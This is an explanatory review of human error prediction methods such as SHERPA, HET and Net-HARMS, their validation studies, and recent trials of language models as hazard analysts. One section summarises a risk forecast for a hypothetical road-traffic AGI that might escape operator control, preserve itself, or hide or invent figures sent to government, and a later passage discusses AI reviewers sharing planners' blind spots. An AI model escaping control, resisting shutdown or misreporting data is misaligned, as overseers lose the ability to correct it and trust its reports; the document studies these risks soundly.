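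Which list is better depends on the consequences of an error. Stanton and Baber worry that an analyst studying a chocolate machine will lose credibility by predicting too many errors that never happen. In a chemical plant, a missed error could kill people, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to discuss, as long as the list is short enough for people to take every row seriously.

### The car radio

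Results were much worse in a 1999 study by Stanton and Young, in which eight novices used SHERPA to predict the errors of people operating a car radio-cassette player. Their predictions reached a validity of only 0.2. Salmon and colleagues, who report the figure, conclude that accuracy depends heavily on the analyst's expertise and the complexity of the device.

If 0.2 is a score on the sensitivity index, it is worse than the 0.5 that the novices would have scored by predicting no errors. If it is a different statistic, such as a correlation, it means that predictions and errors were only weakly related. Neither reading supports the use of the method by novices, even on a device as simple as a car radio. Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits Stanton and Baber's own doubt that a novice could analyse a complex system successfully.

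### SHERPA in the cockpit

Pilots work with much more complex equipment. In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a critical study of modern flight decks. It recommended that, before certifying an aircraft, regulators evaluate new designs for errors they might cause crews to make. Any method for doing this had to work for people with no training in human factors, such as test pilots.

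In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues applied SHERPA to an automatic landing at New Orleans. Eight graduate engineers from outside the aerospace industry learned the method on two other tasks. They then received an HTA of the landing, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on a flight simulator, and predicted errors twice, four weeks apart.

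Accidents are too rare to provide a record of everyday errors, and reports on them seldom mention which knob someone turned. Harris and colleagues therefore sent pilots at three British airlines a questionnaire with 70 questions about the flight deck. It asked whether they had ever made a particular error in this kind of landing, or knew of another pilot who had. They analysed 46 replies. These are some of the commoner errors:

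| Error | Had made it | Knew of another pilot who had |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted the heading knob instead of the speed knob | 78% | 65% |
| Had the wrong barometric pressure set | 46% | 46% |
| Failed to monitor the glideslope and missed it | 39% | 52% |
| Turned the speed knob the wrong way at first | 39% | 37% |
| Left the landing gear up until reminded | 20% | 37% |

The pilots reported 57 types of error between them, and at least one engineer had predicted 52 of these. Harris and colleagues count only four false alarms in the pooled predictions, with 179 correct rejections. The index is then about 0.95, the highest score in any of these studies. Individually the engineers averaged 0.68 at the first attempt and 0.71 at the second. (The text gives about 0.6, but the table of results supports the higher figures.)

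Pooling eight people's predictions appears to turn a mediocre analysis into an excellent one, but the difference in scores shows little about the value of a team because Harris and colleagues must have counted errors in different units for the two scores. Every engineer raised at least 27 false alarms in each attempt, and one raised 116. Pooling combines the false alarms as well as the hits, so the group cannot have fewer false alarms than any of its members. The individual scores are also based on about 104 real errors out of 373 possible ones, while the pooled score is based on 57 out of 240.

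The survey also favored the method. Most of its questions came from a list of possible errors based on the same HTA that the engineers used. An error that the HTA didn't suggest could be recorded only if a pilot mentioned it in an interview or in the written comments, or if the researchers noticed it on a flight. An error counted as real if even one pilot had ever made it or heard of someone who had. This made a hit easier to score than in the chocolate machine test, where somebody had to make the error during 75 purchases.

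Even so, engineers with no experience of aviation predicted most of the errors that pilots reported. Harris and colleagues accept the false alarms in a safety-critical industry, provided that the number of hits also increases.

### The Human Error Template

The FAA's report also led researchers including Stanton, Salmon and Harris to develop a method specifically for flight decks. They built the Human Error Template (HET) by comparing existing lists of error modes with accident case studies and with errors that pilots had reported. HET is a form with twelve error modes. The analyst considers all twelve for every task step in the HTA, without first having to decide whether the step is an action or a check.

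The main short alternative to HET was human error HAZOP, which has ten guidewords that Whalley drew up in 1988. The table compares the two lists with SHERPA's error modes. The matches are approximate because the HAZOP guideword "other than" covers several kinds of wrong action.

| HET error mode | HAZOP guideword | SHERPA error mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fail to execute | Not done | Operation omitted |
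| Task execution incomplete | Part of | Operation incomplete |
| Task executed in the wrong direction | Other than | Operation in wrong direction |
| Wrong task executed | Other than | Wrong operation on right object |
| Task repeated | Repeated | – |
| Task executed on the wrong interface element | Other than | Right operation on wrong object |
| Task executed too early | Sooner than | Operation mistimed |
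| Task executed too late | Later than | Operation mistimed |
| Task executed too much | More than | Operation too little/much |
| Task executed too little | Less than | Operation too little/much |
| Misread information | – | Wrong information obtained |
| Other | – | – |
| – | As well as | – |
| – | Mis-ordered | – |

Both shorter lists include repetition, which SHERPA leaves out. HAZOP also has "as well as", for doing something extra, and "mis-ordered". In Salmon and colleagues' example of a mis-ordered action, the pilot checks the airspeed only after altering the flaps, when the aircraft may already be going too fast for them. HET has no mode for order, though an analyst could record the error as a check made too late. Its "other" mode may help an analyst who has already thought of an unusual error, but it won't prompt anyone to think of one.

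#### Pass or fail

For each credible error, the HET analyst describes the error and its outcome, then rates its likelihood and criticality as low, medium or high. If both ratings are high, that part of the interface fails and is not fit for certification; otherwise it passes. The form has no column for recovery or remedies.

In the published example, the pilot has to turn the speed knob until the display reads 150 knots. The analyst finds four credible errors: turning the knob the wrong way, turning it too far, not turning it far enough, and turning the heading knob instead.

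The rule gives a regulator a clear answer, but that answer can depend on whether an analyst rates an error's probability medium or high. Harris and colleagues publish a row from a SHERPA analysis in which mistakenly using the heading knob has medium probability and high criticality. With those ratings, the control would pass under HET. Yet 36 of the 46 pilots in their survey had made this error themselves. An analyst who had seen the survey would presumably have rated the probability high, but regulators need the method for new flight decks, which have no such survey.

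#### Four methods on one landing

Analysts then used HET, SHERPA, human error HAZOP and HEIST to predict errors in the A320 landing at New Orleans. HET did best, with index scores between 0.7 and 0.8. HAZOP averaged 0.62. HEIST did worst, scoring 0.62 at the first attempt and 0.58 at the second, so its long lists of questions had not made its users more accurate.

SHERPA's rank is harder to establish because the published accounts are difficult to reconcile. Salmon and colleagues write that only HET beat HAZOP, which would put SHERPA no higher than 0.62. But the engineers in the cockpit study scored 0.68 and 0.71 with SHERPA on what appears to be the same landing, and Harris and colleagues cite the four-way comparison as strong evidence that SHERPA was the best technique then available. The gap between SHERPA and HAZOP is probably too small and too dependent on the scoring to guide a choice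 between them.

HET's lead is clearer, but the test favoured it. Its developers consulted a questionnaire about errors in this same landing when they chose its twelve error modes. The other methods came from the nuclear and chemical industries and were developed without that data. A fair test of HET would use a flight task that was not used in its design, or a task outside aviation, where Salmon and colleagues expect the error modes to work too.

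In *Predicting pilot error*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009) returned to the comparison and also pooled the predictions of several analysts using several methods. The pooled list did better than SHERPA, HAZOP or HEIST alone, but not HET alone. They nevertheless recommend using a toolkit of methods and more than one analyst. Their results give little support to this advice for a landing, where HET alone was enough. The advice is more sensible for a new kind of task, since nobody knows beforehand which short list of error modes will suit it.

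### Agreement between analysts

When two analysts independently examined the calibration task from the 1987 study, they identified 60 errors in total, and 70% of these were common to both. Most of the differences arose because one analyst knew the equipment better, and a few because they interpreted the procedures differently. The experiments with students and engineers mostly measured instead whether the same person did equally well on two occasions. On the chocolate machine, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.65 for SHERPA and from 0.36 to 0.67 for TAFEI. In the cockpit, they were about 0.7 for SHERPA. For TAFEI, Stanton and Baber correlated the index scores, not the predictions, so a student could have got the same score both times while predicting different errors.

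### Who ran the tests, and on what

The evidence that a structured method beats unaided judgement comes chiefly from a comparison using one chocolate machine, run by Stanton and Baber, who had invented one of the two methods. HET's developers also tested their own method. Developers know how to teach their own method well, and they choose the task. This doesn't make the results wrong, and publishing the individual counts lets other people check them. Independent tests since 2009 that compare these methods' predictions with observed errors are hard to find.

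SHERPA is less open to this objection, because Embrey took no part in the vending-machine or cockpit studies. The finding that novices over-predict with it is also one of the most believable, because it follows from how the method works. Practice seems to help only sometimes. Harris and colleagues note that false alarms fell with repetition in the earlier study of novices, but the engineers in their own study produced slightly more false alarms the second time, as well as more hits.

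All the tests use tasks with a known procedure. The landing at New Orleans was the most demanding task, but the HTA described a normal approach, with no failures or changes of plan. The scores therefore measure how well analysts predict slips with buttons and knobs, not whether anyone could have predicted the misreading of the gauge at Three Mile Island or whether a technique such as HERA finds errors in goals and plans.

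Short periods of observation also make it difficult to tell which predictions are false alarms. If one buyer in a hundred makes a particular error, there is a 47% chance that it will not occur in 75 purchases. For an error that one buyer in a thousand makes, the chance is 93%. Some of the SHERPA novices' 15 false alarms may therefore have been correct predictions of errors that nobody happened to make during the observation. This hardly matters for a chocolate machine, but a company that fills 5,000 chlorine tankers a year needs to know about errors much rarer than these.

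## Errors that spread between tasks and the Net-HARMS method, 2006 to 2026

Each test in the cockpit or at the chocolate machine involved one person using one piece of equipment. In a hospital, several people help get a drug to a patient, and one person's error may do no harm until someone else acts on it. Lane, Stanton and Harrison (2006), in *Applying hierarchical task analysis to medication administration errors*, divide the process into prescribing, documenting, dispensing or preparation, administering and monitoring. Errors can occur at any stage, but Lane et al. note that responsibility often falls on the nurse. Hospitals have continued to use SHERPA on nurses' work. For instance, *SHERPA Technique as an Approach to Healthcare Error Management and Patient Safety* (2017) covers sixteen nurses on one ward in the Iranian city of Qom.

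Suppose a nurse on a night shift needs sodium chloride to flush a drip and picks up concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart. SHERPA handles this kind of error well. At the step "select ampoule", the analyst considers the error "wrong selection made" and records the patient's death as the consequence. The recovery step is a second nurse's check, and the remedy is to keep the potassium in a locked cupboard.

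The row leaves out why the error had become likely that week. The hospital's buyer had switched to a supplier whose ampoules all look alike, and a manager had cut the night staff to one nurse, so nobody was there to make the second check. Neither decision is a step in the nurse's task, so neither has a row in the table. Each was reasonable by itself, since the buyer was relying on the second check and the manager was relying on the ampoules being easy to tell apart.

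### The case against predicting human error

*State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) reviews sixty years of research on human error and concludes that the field should move on from individual errors to failures of whole systems. Two of the paper's four authors had helped build the older methods: Shorrock developed TRACEr, and Salmon worked on HET.

Their argument depends on a distinction between complicated and complex systems. A jumbo jet is complicated, but engineers can understand it by studying its parts separately and combining what they learn. Once people are part of the system, it becomes complex. People act on what they can see from their position, they adapt to each other, and a small cause can have a large effect. Accidents then come from interactions, which an analyst who studies one component at a time will miss.

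Read and colleagues also object to how people use the phrase "human error". The American road safety agency attributes 94% of crashes to the driver, and others have restated this as "94% of serious accidents are caused by human error". Companies and governments can use such figures to justify replacing people with automation or punishing those who break rules. These measures do not prevent all accidents and sometimes cause them. In 1983, before SHERPA, Erik Hollnagel questioned whether human error exists as a phenomenon, and David Woods urged researchers to study the designs that lead people into error.

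Read and colleagues point out that accident rates in aviation, on roads and on railways have stopped falling in many richer countries. They take this as evidence that the older approach can bring little further improvement, and infer that the remaining accidents are the systemic ones. The plateau is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show that a different method of analysis would lower the rates.

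The complaint about blame applies better to accident investigations than to SHERPA. Every remedy in the video-recorder table changes the machine rather than the user. The history told by Read and colleagues also includes good evidence for studying single steps. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever. In 1947 Fitts and Jones reported that practically all American military pilots, however skilled, sometimes made errors with cockpit controls. They blamed the design. According to Read and colleagues, these errors virtually disappeared as a result of such work. An analyst going through the landing one step at a time could find that design fault in an afternoon, without modelling the wider organisation. However, this kind of analysis would not reveal the part played by the hospital's buyer and manager.

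### How Net-HARMS works

The Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS) is meant to find both kinds of problem. Dallat, Salmon and Goode published it in 2018, after working on accidents in outdoor education. *Injury in the Wild* (Dallat and Salmon, 2017) uses the case of a flash flood that trapped a school party in New Zealand's Mangatepopo Gorge, where a teacher and six students drowned. *More than People, Equipment and Environment* (Dallat, 2018) found that risk assessments for such trips concentrated on the people leading the activity, the equipment and the surroundings. They tended to miss the design and planning of the trip, where earlier accident analyses had found contributing causes. A few methods covered the whole system, but practitioners had trouble using them.

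Hutchinson, in *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*, summarises the procedure and quotes the 2018 paper at length. The analyst works through it in this order:

1. Write an HTA of the whole programme, including the work of the people who design, plan and review it.
2. Apply error modes adapted from SHERPA to each task. Each credible failure is a "task risk". The analyst can rate its probability and criticality as low, medium or high, and then proposes a control.
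3. Redraw the HTA as a network, with a line between any two tasks that affect each other.
4. Take each task risk along each line, and ask what that failure would do to the task at the other end. The answer is an "emergent risk".
5. Propose a control for each emergent risk.

The last step is needed even when both tasks already have controls, as an invented example shows. Before a rafting trip, an organiser collects medical forms from parents, and later a leader packs the first-aid kit from a list based on those forms. The parent of a student with asthma leaves the asthma question blank. The control on packing is a checklist, and the leader ticks every item on it, but the blank answer means the inhaler isn't on the list, so the leader doesn't pack one. A control for the link between the two tasks would be to telephone any parent whose form has a gap.

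A careful analyst using SHERPA might have written "leader does not know about the asthma" in the consequence column. With Net-HARMS, finding that consequence depends less on luck, because the analyst has to follow every failure along every line of the task network.

The result depends on which tasks the analyst links. An incomplete backup at the first step of the server migration matters most if the agent deletes the old database at the last step. An analyst who linked only consecutive steps would miss this connection.

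### A five-day rafting trip

Dallat, Salmon and Goode tried Net-HARMS on a five-day camping and rafting programme. Hutchinson quotes most of the counts below, and the rest are calculated from ratios in the same passages.

| Part of the programme | Task risks | Emergent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Design, planning and review | 141 | 1,131 |
| Running the trip | 94 | 232 |
| Total | 235 | 1,363 |

Dallat and her colleagues call it "sobering" that emergent risks outnumber task risks by 5.8 to one, and that most of them arise away from the river. But the number of emergent risks depends heavily on the number of lines, because one failure can produce an emergent risk for each line its task has. Planning affects nearly everything that comes after it, so its total was bound to be high. The table shows where a failure could spread, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

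They then compared the predictions with 351 incident reports. Net-HARMS had predicted all but four of the 119 contributory factors in the reports, but 1,476 of its predicted risks appeared in none of them. Only about 7% of its predictions matched anything in the reports, compared with nearly 30% for the novices who used SHERPA on the chocolate machine. A team that discussed each of the 1,598 risks for five minutes would need more than three working weeks.

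Dallat and her colleagues reply that a false alarm may be a risk that has not hurt anyone yet, and that the people who file reports rarely record causes higher up in an organisation. Dallat and Salmon present data from Australia's national reporting scheme that support the second point. Reports on 363 incidents that caused injuries in 2015 and 2016 cite participants' judgement 118 times, a supervisor's design of the activity 40 times, and senior managers' risk assessment five times.

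This is a fair defence of the bad result, but it also weakens the good one. About 80% of the predictions concern design, planning and review, which the reports contain little about. Most of the 115 hits are therefore probably about the trip itself, which ordinary risk assessments already cover. The comparison can't show whether the new part of the method, the search for emergent risks in planning, predicts anything.

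#### Tests by other analysts

In a later study, *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode had two groups of people apply the method. They compared the results with an analysis that Dallat and Salmon had written themselves, with outside review, so the study measured how far other people agreed with the developers, not whether the predicted failures happen. Individuals did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's analyses. Experts in the field thought some of the false alarms might be credible risks.

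In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared Net-HARMS with three other methods on an imaginary manual job. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) performed best, with the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. In STPA, the analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system and asks how each control action could be unsafe, for example by coming too late. However, a single analyst applied each method, so the result may reflect that person's skill as much as the method.

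In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon lists among the discipline's long-standing problems a lack of evidence on reliability and validity and a shortage of methods that can predict behaviour. The evidence for the step-by-step methods is also weak, but researchers have at least compared some of the methods' predictions with errors they watched people make.

### An imagined AI system that runs the roads

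Several of the same researchers have used network methods to look for risks in AI systems that do not exist yet. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI) called MILTON that manages all road traffic in one Australian state around 2050. An AGI is a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks as well as a person. MILTON controls autonomous vehicles, signs and cameras, and its goals are to make the roads safe, efficient, environmentally sustainable and economical. A team of technicians monitors it.

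Instead of Net-HARMS, McLean and colleagues used a related method, the "Broken Links" version of Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which Stanton and a colleague had published in 2017. Analysts draw one network of tasks and another of agents, meaning the people, organisations and machines involved. They list the information that has to pass along each link. To find risks, they suppose that one item fails to arrive and write down what would follow. The method has no list of error modes because it considers only one kind of failure, which in SHERPA would be "information not communicated".

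One published link runs from MILTON to the state government and carries data on crashes and injuries. Suppose that autonomous vehicles start to collide with each other in some new way. MILTON has the data, but the government doesn't receive them, so officials don't see the trend and leave their road safety policy as it was. MILTON may be controlling the traffic exactly as its designers intended, and the new kind of crash continues. These are some of the other links, slightly reworded:

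| From | To | Information that does not arrive | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILTON | Vehicle manufacturers | Crash and injury data | Vehicles protect their occupants no better than before |
| Connected autonomous vehicles | MILTON | Traffic status | MILTON cannot plan efficient routes |
| Management of the AGI | Operation of the AGI | MILTON's objectives | MILTON may pursue its own goals and escape its operators' control |
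| MILTON | Its human controllers | MILTON's plans | Controllers do not know what it is planning and may lose control |

The analysis produced 363 risks, 141 from the tasks and 222 from the agents. The task network has only 15 links, so each one accounts for about nine risks. One risk can belong to several categories:

| Category | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Safety | 183 |
| Efficiency | 132 |
| Public relations | 73 |
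| Environment | 21 |
| MILTON removing itself from human control | 21 |
| Economic performance | 18 |
| MILTON preserving itself | 3 |

McLean and colleagues think the public relations risks are new to research on AGI. If MILTON does not explain itself or respond to complaints, the public may distrust it, and the government may have to remove it even if it makes the roads safer.

#### What the forecast can show

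A forecast like this is most useful as a list of requirements. The last link in the table of examples implies that the controllers need to see MILTON's plans in a form they can assess. This is sensible advice even if no one builds MILTON, and a designer can follow it without knowing how probable the failure is.

The predicted outcomes are less well supported. A machine that doesn't receive its objectives might escape from its operators, but it might equally stop working or carry on with the previous day's objectives. McLean and colleagues predict an escape by drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that any sufficiently intelligent agent will develop certain sub-goals, such as preventing its own deactivation. The broken link shows only where information is missing, so an analyst who rejected the thesis would enter a different outcome in the same row.

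The method also overlooks information that arrives but is false. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON might hide figures that make it look bad, which counts as a broken link. If MILTON instead sent invented figures to the government, the link would be intact. SHERPA has one error mode for "wrong information communicated" and another for incomplete information. Checking every link for missing, wrong and incomplete information would catch more errors, but would require about three times as many questions.

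The published network of agents has 546 links, but McLean and colleagues broke only those with MILTON at one end, about 31 going by MILTON's scores in the network analysis. They therefore left out failures between other agents, such as the police and the emergency services, and they acknowledge that they present only a subset of the risks. They also left out cyber-attacks. One analyst identified the risks and the others reviewed them, but nobody outside the team checked them. There is no MILTON to observe, so nobody can sort the 363 predictions into hits and false alarms.

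### Later work on AI and other new technology

In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues applied Broken Links again, with a companion method, to an imagined combat aircraft controlled by an AGI. They sorted the risks into five categories: poor performance, misaligned goals, superintelligence, excessive control and enfeeblement.

The closest application of Net-HARMS itself is *Prospectively identifying risks and controls for advanced brain-computer interfaces* by King, Read and Salmon (2025). They looked at what could go wrong if such devices came into broad use across society. They thought some of the controls they identified were practical, but that the set as a whole needed to be more systematic.

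Work on the AI systems that companies already build has used STPA instead of Net-HARMS. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies STPA to how people develop an AI system and integrate it into a product, and counts only a handful of earlier examples. A Net-HARMS analyst would also face the difficulties it lists. People often can't see how an AI system reaches its output or be sure what it can do, which makes it hard to judge which failures are credible at a given task.

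Salmon wrote in *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (2025) that researchers had still done little work on how AI interacts with the wider systems it is used in. Published Net-HARMS analyses of an AI system in use are hard to find, which may be partly because the method takes so long. McLean and colleagues needed three online workshops to imagine MILTON and a two-day meeting to draft its networks before they began breaking links. That is too long to spend on each AI-generated plan that needs approval.

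## Language models as error analysts, 2023 to 2026

Even the quickest of the older methods is too slow for AI-generated plans. In the flight-deck study, people using the Human Error Template took about an hour to analyse 32 task steps. If a company's AI agents proposed 100 plans a day, each with 20 steps, reviewing them at that pace would take about 65 hours, a full day's work for eight people. The template also has no column for recovery. It is more realistic to have a machine do the first pass and a person check the rows that matter. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is the obvious candidate for the first pass because it can process a plan written in ordinary English.

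For the server migration described earlier, the machine would have four jobs:

- Break down the task. "Copy the records" may hide several steps, such as copying attached files and access permissions.
- Classify the steps. Comparing the record counts is a check, and the other four steps are actions.
- Judge which errors are credible. SHERPA has ten error modes for an action and six for a check, which makes 46 questions for five steps.
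- Fill in the consequences and recovery steps, such as what an incomplete backup would lead to and how late the agent could still make another.

A model can answer 46 questions in about a minute, but judging which ones should be answered "no" is hard, and human novices also struggled with it.

### Early systems

The first experiments gave models a smaller role. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had an analyst chat with ChatGPT about the possible causes of a hazard in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. They concluded that the answers could be useful to a human analyst.

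Other researchers used language models to find errors described in accident reports. The classifier in Johnson's (2023) *Natural Language Tools for Human Reliability Analysis* found 70% of the human factors in the reports, and 83% of the factors it flagged were correct. On automatic summaries of the same reports, the figures fell to 61% and 72%. A model that reviews a summary of a plan might lose information in the same way.

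In *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, Irshad and Walsh (2024) at NASA aimed to give designers a list of errors they could use before a new aircraft exists. Software grouped the stated causes of 3,826 aviation and 2,979 railway accidents and incidents by similar wording, producing 260 aviation topics and 208 railway topics. Experts then identified the topics that involved human error and searched the reports for the conditions and mechanisms behind each one. They found fourteen errors in aviation and nine on railways, with three common to both: failing to comply with a procedure, failing to maintain speed and "misrepresenting a signal".

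Every error on this list has happened, whereas some errors that an analyst predicts with SHERPA may not have. But the method leaves out rare errors, because a topic had to appear in at least three reports, and it can't find errors that have never happened. It also produces a general list and doesn't show which step of a particular task is at risk. Irshad told ASME, in *Lessons from the Past*, that the method should complement analysts rather than replace them, and that the team was exploring a chat assistant for a hazard analysis tool.

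*KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a full analysis. It is built around IDHEAS, a family of human reliability methods from the NRC with published tables of error probabilities. Four agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each analyse one aspect of a described case: the task, its context, the mental activities involved, or the time limits. The model then suggests which table entries apply, an expert accepts or corrects the suggestions, and the software looks up the probability.

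Xiao and colleagues tested KRAIL on 96 cases and counted it as correct if its top five answers included the right one. In the 59 cases about how familiar people were with the situation, it got the task description right 62% of the time. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised this to 95%. For the relevant performance shaping factor, the figure rose from 63% to 78%. KRAIL took about 100 seconds per case, much less than a PhD student needed.

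The scores are generous because an expert still has to pick the right answer out of five, and a language model helped prepare the test cases. They also measure the choice of table entries, not the quality of the task breakdown. Xiao and colleagues compared results with and without the four agents and found an uneven benefit. In the familiarity cases, the agents changed some answers about performance shaping factors, and 57% of those changes were for the worse. The percentages could come from as few as seven answers, so the comparison can't show whether the breakdown helps.

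### Following the method

A model can have a great deal of information about a power station and still do the analysis wrongly. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write two accident scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures at a nuclear power station, and then to analyse them with IDHEAS-ECA, one of the NRC's methods. Two of the method's developers reviewed the output.

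The scenarios were technically coherent, and the model identified the important actions the operators had to take. But it skipped the narrative of events, the timeline and the task analysis, all of which IDHEAS-ECA requires. The reviewers would have merged four of the six possible failures it listed, because operators alternate between cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure, and the other two tasks are part of that work. The model also mixed in terms from other methods. For example, it rated "teamwork" where IDHEAS-ECA has "interteam coordination", which the reviewers said this accident does not usually need. It also drew conclusions about the "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated a probability.

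Leaving out the task analysis is the most serious of these faults for anyone reviewing plans this way, because without it a reader can't tell which steps the model has covered. The test involved one model and one type of accident, and newer models may follow the method better.

In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) proposes giving the model one step of the method at a time. Each step specifies the information the model needs, the sources it may use, the form of the output and the conditions for stopping. If a procedure is missing, the model has to report the gap instead of assuming what the procedure contains. In the server migration, this rule would make the model mark "the backup can be restored" as unsupported, since nothing in the plan tests it. Hildebrandt offers no trial results and acknowledges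 that a completed form can still rest on weak evidence.

Expert coaching is another way to guide a model, and several studies have tried it with STPA, the control-based method that did best in the comparison with Net-HARMS. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT might be inadequate for STPA without human help but might outperform experts if people designed the process carefully. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), after rounds of coaching, ChatGPT produced some of the items it had missed but not others.

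Iyenghar (2025) used ChatGPT for risk analyses of four kinds of machinery, including motorized gates, and reports full agreement with the reference analyses after expert feedback. That agreement reflects the work of both the model and the expert. If an expert has to correct a table until it is right, the model's first draft saves much less work than intended.

Two other projects use language models to support an analysis rather than to produce a finished one. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) have language models play the members of a control-room team to study failures such as a late diagnosis or a junior operator who keeps quiet. *Prototype of a Generative AI–Based Analogy Application for Human Error Case Analysis* uses a model to prompt an analyst's own reasoning about industrial accidents.

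### Long lists of implausible errors

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores a language model's HTA, SHERPA table or human error HAZOP against experts' work or observed errors. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, from Embrey's firm, explains how to extend SHERPA to tasks that people and AI systems share, but reports no test. *Identifying ambiguity and potential violations in standard operating procedures* describes a tool that uses a small language model trained on accident reports to flag written steps that are ambiguous or that people are likely to violate. The tool covers only a small part of what SHERPA does.

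The best evidence comes from two related methods. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same prompt and the same diagram of pipes and instruments, then compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. This was an ordinary HAZOP of a chemical process, not the version for human error.

All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Similarity is therefore a poor test of an error analysis. The most productive model, Gemini, generated 34 scenarios per worksheet, and even at 37% validity, more than 20 of those would be invalid. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, but someone still has to read the scenarios. The safeguards were also weak, since most were procedures for people to follow rather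 than changes to the equipment.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, got better results from language models when people were more involved. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways a process can fail, rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings to give a risk score. The team studied the use of software that plans radiotherapy for cancer patients. Experts had already analysed this process twice, and one analysis listed 290 failures. Team members used their own approaches to question four models, and one member supplied the user manual.

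The models produced 190 suggestions. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 failures that the earlier analyses had missed. Only three of the 79 scored above 125, the threshold for high risk. All three concerned responsibility, such as staff skipping a quality check because they assume the software has already done it. Two groups of users in South Africa said their safeguards made this unlikely, but agreed that people could become complacent. Someone approving plans that a machine has already reviewed could become complacent in the same way.

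The models were much worse at rating the failures than at suggesting them. Their average severity rating was 7.3, against the experts' 4.1, and their average risk score was 110, against the experts' 36. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher-scoring version when merging duplicates. Still, if an average failure scores nearly as high as the threshold, the ratings don't help a reviewer decide what to read first, just as a SHERPA table wouldn't if nearly every row were marked critical.

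*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* reports a study of six consumer products in which safety professionals judged ChatGPT better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at other parts of risk assessment. They also found errors and inconsistencies in some of its output.

Few of these studies report hits, misses and false alarms in a form that allows a sensitivity index:

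| What the models did | Real items found | Output that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged human factors in accident reports | 70% | 17% |
| Wrote HAZOP worksheets from a diagram | Not reported | 63% to 81% of scenarios |
| Suggested failures in radiotherapy planning | Unknown, because the team removed failures already on record | 23% of suggestions |

The last two figures depend on experts' opinions of what is valid or relevant. Nobody watched to see whether the predicted failures happened.

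### Blind spots that planner and reviewer share

False alarms take time to delete, but the reviewer can see them, whereas a missing row is harder to notice. If the model that left address changes during the migration out of the plan also reviews it, the model may omit them again.

The arithmetic is the same as for THERP's two gauges. Suppose the planning model leaves a serious gap in one plan in twenty, and the reviewing model misses one gap in twenty. If the failures are independent, one plan in 400 reaches the approver with an unflagged gap. If the reviewer has all the planner's blind spots, the figure is one in twenty, the same as with no review. If it shares half of those blind spots and misses one in twenty of the other gaps, the figure is about one in 38, which is much closer to the rate with no review than to one in 400.

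Hildebrandt suggests giving separate agents the roles of analyst, evidence reviewer and calculation checker, but warns of false confidence when they share "the same model and the same blind spots". Hildebrandt argues this point without measuring it, and nobody seems to have measured how often a planning model and a reviewing model miss the same error in a task.

Some indirect evidence comes from the steam generator study, in which one model wrote the scenarios and then analysed them. Hildebrandt and Arigi noticed that two of the pressure settings in the scenarios might belong to different designs of power station, and they don't report that the model's analysis caught this. They hadn't asked it to look for such conflicts, so this is only suggestive. KRAIL's four agents all ran on one model and gave uneven results, which also gives little reason to expect much from adding more copies. In the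 STPA exercise, ChatGPT never found some items, even with repeated prompting.

Different models also make some of the same suggestions. In the radiotherapy study, 67 of the 146 relevant suggestions were duplicates. But human analysts overlap too, as the two who examined the calibration task did. Some of this agreement arises because competent analysts notice the same obvious problems.

The case for pooling results is fairly strong. Together, the four models found 79 failures that two expert analyses had missed, and the engineers in the cockpit study also found more errors as a group than alone. Hildebrandt cites research outside human reliability analysis in which several copies of a model gave more accurate answers after criticising each other's. This suggests that even a reviewer with the same blind spots can catch some mistakes.

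Nair and colleagues varied the people, the prompts and the documents along with the models, so their study can't show which of these produced the new failures. A company reviewing a plan could vary all four. For the server migration, it could use a different model as the reviewer and give it a record of how often customers change their details, which the planner never had. Each extra reviewer will add false alarms, which someone has to remove before the list reaches the person who approves the plan.

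## SHERPA's error modes compared with the failures of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

A person or model reviewing an AI-generated plan needs a list of errors to look for. SHERPA's 24 error modes are based on people operating valves and control panels, and Salmon and colleagues describe such lists as domain-specific. Since 2025, researchers have published several collections of AI agent failures, which can now be compared with SHERPA's list.

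### Records of agent failures

The log of an agent's run includes each tool call (a command sent to another program, such as a database query) and the reply. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven systems in which several agents work together, on more than 200 tasks. It presents MAST, a list of fourteen failure modes developed with six expert annotators, which includes repeated steps and incorrect verification.

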